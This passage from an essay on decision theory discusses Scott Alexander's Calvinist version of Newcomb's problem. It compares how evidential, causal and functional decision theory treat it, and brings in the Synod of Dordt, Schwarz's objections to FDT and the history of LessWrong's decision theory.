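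Some philosophers have tried to extend the defence to deliberation. In *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Huttegger studies mathematical models of how an agent's beliefs change as she deliberates. Others had used such models to argue that the tickle defence fails in Newcomb's problem, but Huttegger argues that it works when we understand rational deliberation properly. A Calvinist who has almost decided to sin already expects to be damned, so he would learn little from actually sinning. However, he came to expect this by deliberating, and Alexander could say that election has its effect during that deliberation.

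### What critics of EDT reply

Critics object that the tickle defence makes good decisions depend on observing the hidden cause, or at least its effects on the mind, which doctors often can't do. If doctors give a drug mainly to the sickest patients, those who receive it may die more often even though it helps them. A doctor who looked only at the death rates would withhold it. Defenders of EDT answer that a sensible doctor knows more than the death rates, including why patients received the drug. The critics reply that anyone who uses this knowledge properly is reasoning about causes, which EDT was supposed to make unnecessary.

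Others have looked for cases where the defence doesn't apply. *Smoking Lesion Steelman* describes a version of the smoking lesion that avoids an objection to the original. CDT solves it correctly, but a form of EDT that chooses the best policy in advance doesn't.

Isaacs and Levinstein give a more detailed example. Captors toss a fair coin and will torture a prisoner, John, if it lands tails. In each of two rounds they show him a light, which is red 90% of the time if the coin landed tails and 10% of the time if it landed heads. When John sees red, he can pay $1 to make sure any later light is red too. The captors then erase his memory, so he never knows which round he is in, and he is certain he makes the same choice every time he sees red.

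Paying does nothing to prevent the torture, but it makes a red light weaker evidence of torture, since the light might be red only because he paid earlier. In one version of the case, John's probability of torture after seeing red is 90% if he doesn't pay and about 86.7% if he does. Under EDT, he should therefore pay. The tickle defence doesn't change this, because the evidence comes from his actual choice, whatever he felt beforehand.

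This is a serious problem for EDT as a general theory, but it's a weaker argument against the virtuous Calvinist. Prisoners who pay are tortured just as often as those who don't, whereas virtuous Calvinists go to Heaven more often than sinful ones. Isaacs and Levinstein also deny that taking one box shows that EDT is irrational, since functional decision theory also recommends one box, yet agrees with CDT that John shouldn't pay. Alexander could therefore reject EDT and still have a reason to live virtuously, provided God's decree is enough like a prediction.

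## Whether God's decree works like a prediction

Several of Alexander's readers thought God's decree doesn't work like a prediction. One of them, roland, pointed out that the being in Newcomb's problem decides what to put in the closed box based on what you will do, whereas Calvin's God doesn't decide anyone's fate that way. Another agreed, adding that a God who elects people because he knows how they will act is closer to the God of Arminianism, a rival doctrine.

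### What the Synod of Dordt ruled

The commenters were right about the theology. Jacob Arminius had questioned several of Calvin's teachings, and his followers came to hold that God elects the people whose faith he foresees. The Dutch Reformed churches, joined by delegates from eight foreign countries, rejected this view at Dordrecht in 1618 and 1619. They ruled that election took place "not on the basis of foreseen faith" or holiness, as translated in the Modern History Sourcebook's *The Canons of the Synod of Dordt, 1618-1619*. In their view, faith and holiness are effects of election, and its only cause is God's good pleasure.

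In Alexander's version, sin plays no part in why God damns people, but the Synod held that God punishes the reprobate for their unbelief and all their other sins. This difference doesn't give a selfish man a reason to reform, since the Synod also held that everyone already deserves damnation because of Adam, and that God has decided not to give the reprobate the faith that would save them.

The Canons contain some advice for Aaron and Zachary. They deny that the doctrine makes God's children careless, but accept that people who take election for granted or chatter about it, as Aaron does, usually become careless. They advise anyone who doesn't yet feel a living faith to keep using the means by which God produces it, and not to assume that he is reprobate.

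Howell makes the analogy with Newcomb's problem work by changing the theology. His God chooses the elect "based upon his infallible prediction" of whether they will sin, just as the predictor fills the box based on a prediction. Howell concludes that the Calvinists were one-boxers ahead of their time, but the view he defends is closer to that of the Arminians. Even that view is open to the two-boxer's objection that pious Jacob, on reaching Heaven, should regret having missed his chance with Goody Whitfield.

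### Theories that distinguish a predictor from a lesion

The theological objection doesn't change what EDT or CDT recommends. EDT's recommendation depends only on how likely election is given each act, whether God foresaw the act or caused it. Under CDT, what matters is whether the Calvinist can still change God's decision, and he can't in either case.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) show this in *Functional Decision Theory* by renaming the parts of an EDT agent's model of Newcomb's problem. A disposition to take both boxes becomes the lesion, an empty box becomes death, and taking both boxes becomes smoking. The result is a model of the smoking lesion with the same probabilities, so without the tickle defence, an EDT agent who takes one box must also refuse to smoke. A CDT agent's model can be relabelled in the same way, and she takes both boxes and smokes.

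Three related theories do treat the cases differently. Eliezer Yudkowsky, LessWrong's founder, devised timeless decision theory (TDT). In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2009), he tells an agent to choose as though she controlled the output of the abstract computation she is carrying out, including everywhere else it is run or simulated. Updateless decision theory (UDT) grew out of Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). Dai imagines an agent as a program that receives an input and must return an output. For each possible output, the program works out what would follow if it were returned everywhere that the same program, or an equivalent one, receives that input. The program doesn't first use the input to revise its probabilities, which is why the theory is called updateless.

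Functional decision theory (FDT) is the most recent of the three. In a simplified form that matches the earlier formulas for EDT and CDT, it scores an act as

FDT: U(A) = Σ P(K | do(D = A)) V(A, K)

Here D is the output of the agent's decision procedure, and do(D = A) means that she imagines this output being A, changes whatever depends on it, and leaves everything else as it was. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this dependence with two calculators on opposite sides of the world. If one shows that 6288 + 1048 is 7336, the other will too, although neither affects the other. A good predictor has something like a second calculator, because she works out your decision by modelling how you make it. But if both calculators happen to be pink, making one green wouldn't change the colour of the other.

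With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, an FDT agent therefore expects $990,000 from taking one box and $11,000 from taking both. In the smoking lesion, her chance of cancer is the same whichever choice her procedure produces, so she smokes. Yudkowsky had earlier distinguished the two problems by asking whether a CDT agent would bind herself in advance. She would bind herself to take one box if she could do it before the prediction, because this would cause the predictor to fill the box, but she wouldn't bind herself not to smoke, because that wouldn't remove the lesion.

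Yudkowsky and Soares admit that the smoking lesion is an awkward case for comparing decision theories. To make it work, they have to assume that the agent doesn't know whether she likes smoking. They also note that nobody would smoke in a population of EDT agents, so smoking couldn't be correlated with the lesion. They recommend that philosophers abandon the example.

### One box and a life of sin

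On LessWrong, kallisti used FDT to argue that Alexander's comparison fails. Theologians say that God elects people *ante praevisa merita*, before any foreseen merits. Since he doesn't consult a prediction, his decree doesn't depend on the Calvinist's decision procedure. An FDT agent should therefore take one box in Newcomb's problem but choose debauchery in the Calvinist's case, as a CDT agent would.

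With the earlier numbers, if God elects people based on a prediction that is 99% accurate, FDT gives the same scores as EDT and favours virtue. If his decree doesn't depend on the person's decision procedure, FDT gives the same scores as CDT, and sin scores 10 more than virtue. The table shows each theory's advice, leaving aside the tickle defence.

| | Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion | God elects on a prediction | God elects unconditionally |
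|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EDT** | One box | Don't smoke | Virtue | Virtue |
| **CDT** | Both boxes | Smoke | Sin | Sin |
| **FDT** | One box | Smoke | Virtue | Sin, if kallisti is right |

Alexander's "if and only if" holds for EDT and CDT however God elects people, but it fails for FDT if election is unconditional. Nebu, the commenter who would sin but take one box, had already given much the same reason in 2009, without a theory to support it. Nebu argued that God made Nebu the way Nebu is, while the being with the boxes only observes. Nebu then began to doubt the distinction, because a being that never errs could have hidden the boxes in the age of the dinosaurs, which looks a lot like predestination.

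The blog post *A box of smoking sin* (2011) applied TDT to Alexander's Calvinists and reached the same three verdicts as kallisti, which are to take one box, smoke and sin. It adds that this advice makes sense only if the link between election and conduct has exceptions. If the damned always sin, then a man's connection to God determines how he lives, and his decision theory makes no difference. This is a fair worry about Alexander's version. But it means that the advice applies when the link is 99.99% reliable and does not apply when the link is perfect, which is the same sort of jump that makes Kment's theory hard to believe.

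### Filling the box first

One way to test kallisti's argument is to change Newcomb's problem so that, as in Calvinism, the reward is decided first and that decision causes your behavior. A LessWrong commenter imagined that Omega, the site's usual name for the predictor, first decides whether to give you the million. It then puts a device in the box that acts on your brain to make you take one box if the money is there and both if it isn't. You still feel as if you are deciding normally. The commenter thought this was exactly the smoking lesion, and that anyone who would take one box here should also refuse to smoke.

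FDT seems to recommend taking both boxes, since Omega decided about the money without considering how you reason. That supports kallisti. Critics objected that you have no choice in this case, because Omega would make any mind act the same way. The commenter replied that the laws of physics also determine what we do, much as Alexander had said about getting out of bed. But physics normally works through a person's reasoning, so someone who reasoned differently would often act differently. Omega's device would cancel out any such difference.

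Two other commenters argued over a hypothetical device in the brain that perfectly matches smoking with cancer. Nobody knows whether the device predicts smoking or causes it. One commenter asked what would happen if somebody persuaded everyone to give up smoking. Nobody would die of cancer if the device predicts smoking, but the same people would die as before if it causes smoking. The other replied that if the device causes smoking, you could persuade only people whose devices were already set to make them abstain.

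By this test, the Synod's God isn't a predictor. The Canons say that he chose a definite number of particular people, and that this number can't shrink. A preacher who converts a whole town adds nobody to Heaven, although God may be using him to bring the elect to faith. If God elected people based on a prediction, the preacher might increase the number who go to Heaven.

### A God who has to look ahead

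Omega's device can make anyone do anything. Suppose instead that God works only through people's own reasoning. He first chooses a soul for Heaven, for reasons unrelated to conduct. He wants this soul to live piously, so he must give it a mind that will choose piety. To find one, he has to work out what each possible mind would decide. He gives the minds that would choose sin to the reprobate.

Election is still unconditional, because God chose the soul before he considered any minds. But he also predicted what each mind would do before assigning it. A Calvinist who follows kallisti's argument and sins has a mind that God would never have given to one of the elect, so he is bound for Hell. He is bound for Heaven if his decision procedure outputs virtue. FDT would then score virtue at 1,000 and sin at 10. The lesion involves no such prediction, because it gives people a love of smoking regardless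 of what they will decide to do about it.

Whether this defeats kallisti depends on what the Calvinist thinks he is. If he is the soul, God settled his fate before choosing his mind, and a different decision would only have meant that the same soul received a different mind. If he is the mind, his decision bears on whether he goes to heaven or hell. FDT seems to favour the view that he is the mind, since under FDT the agent thinks of herself as a decision procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares apply it to a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, where the agent can see the million and still takes only that box. She reasons that if her procedure took both, she would probably be looking at an empty box.

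The Canons don't clearly favour either picture. They say that God softens the hearts of the elect, "however hard", which sounds more like Omega's device than a search for a suitable mind. But they reject only the idea that God elected people because of the piety he foresaw. He could still foresee the piety that election will produce. So kallisti is right that God doesn't elect anyone because of a prediction. But to show that the decree doesn't depend on how the Calvinist reasons, kallisti would also have to show that God needs no prediction to carry it out.

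### Virtue that comes from an argument

Alexander had conceded that he would sin if God accepted only people who were virtuous by nature, a condition he took from a separate LessWrong discussion about repentance. Another commenter made the same distinction, arguing that you should be virtuous if the elect are virtuous for all sorts of reasons, but that you may as well sin if they are virtuous because they naturally want to be.

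This concession holds even under EDT. By this rule, a man who needed an argument to make him virtuous is going to Hell whatever he does, so virtue is worth 0 to him and sin is worth 10. Alexander's case for piety therefore requires that people who argue their way to virtue go to Heaven as reliably as people born inclined to it. He assumed this in his example of a trillion Calvinists, who had all been through the argument.

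Yudkowsky and Soares would call such a God unfair. They think a problem may fairly reward people for what they are going to do, because anyone can do it, but not for how they reach the decision. Otherwise, a problem that rewards only people who always pick the alphabetically first option would count as fair. The Synod would also reject this God if he elects people for their native disposition, because it condemned the teaching that someone must first be humble and "disposed to eternal life" for God to elect him to faith. A Calvinist could still believe that God gives the elect a natural love of virtue, in which case a man who finds none in himself has reason to worry.

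### Schwarz's objections to FDT

FDT is controversial. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal and published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory*. In his example, a single payment of $1 to a blackmailer would save you from ruin. FDT tells you to refuse, because blackmailers seldom target people who refuse. Schwarz replies that you are already being blackmailed, so you can no longer avoid it. He would also take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, so he would presumably tell even Howell's Calvinist to sin.

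In another of his examples, a man knows that having children would make him miserable. His father probably faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT ruled out having children, the man would probably not exist, so under FDT he should have them and be miserable. The Calvinist whose mind God selected is in a similar position, since his good behavior results from how he came to be who he is. Anyone who finds the father example absurd should also be suspicious of that argument for piety.

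The commenter artifax replied that the situations in which FDT does badly could never arise if the predictions in these examples were perfect, and would be rare if the predictions were merely good. In the father example, each generation would need a miserable parent before it, and the series has to start somewhere. Schwarz answered that he had always meant imperfect predictions. He accepted that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population, but he would judge a theory by how well people do in the decisions they face, however they came to face them. He admitted that he couldn't prove this was the better test. This is the old disagreement between one-boxers and two-boxers, which FDT doesn't resolve.

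Schwarz has a more technical objection that matters more for the Calvinist. An FDT agent has to imagine a fixed procedure giving an output it doesn't give, which is like imagining that a sum has a different answer. In ordinary logic anything follows from a mathematical falsehood, so it is unclear what else she should imagine changing. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that they have no general method for working out what depends on a procedure's output, and call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. Kallisti and a defender of piety disagree about exactly this kind of dependence. The Calvinist can use FDT to decide how to live only after he has decided, on other grounds, what God's decree depends on.

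### The post's place in LessWrong's decision theory

Alexander's post appeared on 9 March 2009, shortly before LessWrong's best-known work on decision theory. On 19 March, Vladimir Nesov published *Counterfactual Mugging*. In it, Omega has tossed a fair coin and asks you for $100 because it landed tails. If it had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay after tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average. After tails, paying gets you nothing and isn't even evidence of a good outcome, so this is a harder test than the Calvinist's choice. Wei Dai used Nesov's puzzle as his first example when he introduced UDT on 13 August, and Yudkowsky summarized TDT six days later.

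None of these three posts mentions Alexander's Calvinists. Nesov and Yudkowsky both link to an earlier essay by Yudkowsky on Newcomb's problem, and Dai says only that he is combining ideas from the forum with his own. Yudkowsky and Soares name Dai and several philosophers as people who had explored similar ideas, but they don't name Alexander.

Yudkowsky evidently knew about the post, because Alexander mentions in a comment what he had "said to Eliezer" about it. The only traceable influence runs from Yudkowsky to Alexander, who relied on Yudkowsky's essay "Thou Art Physics" to defend his use of the word "choose". Yudkowsky later wrote that this essay had explained part of the thinking behind TDT without naming the theory. Alexander's Calvinist example seems to have been more useful in later arguments about these theories. In the dispute over the device that matches smoking with cancer, the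 commenter who would give up smoking quoted Alexander's remark that the decision theorists could go to hell, and added that anyone who disagreed about smoking could die of cancer.
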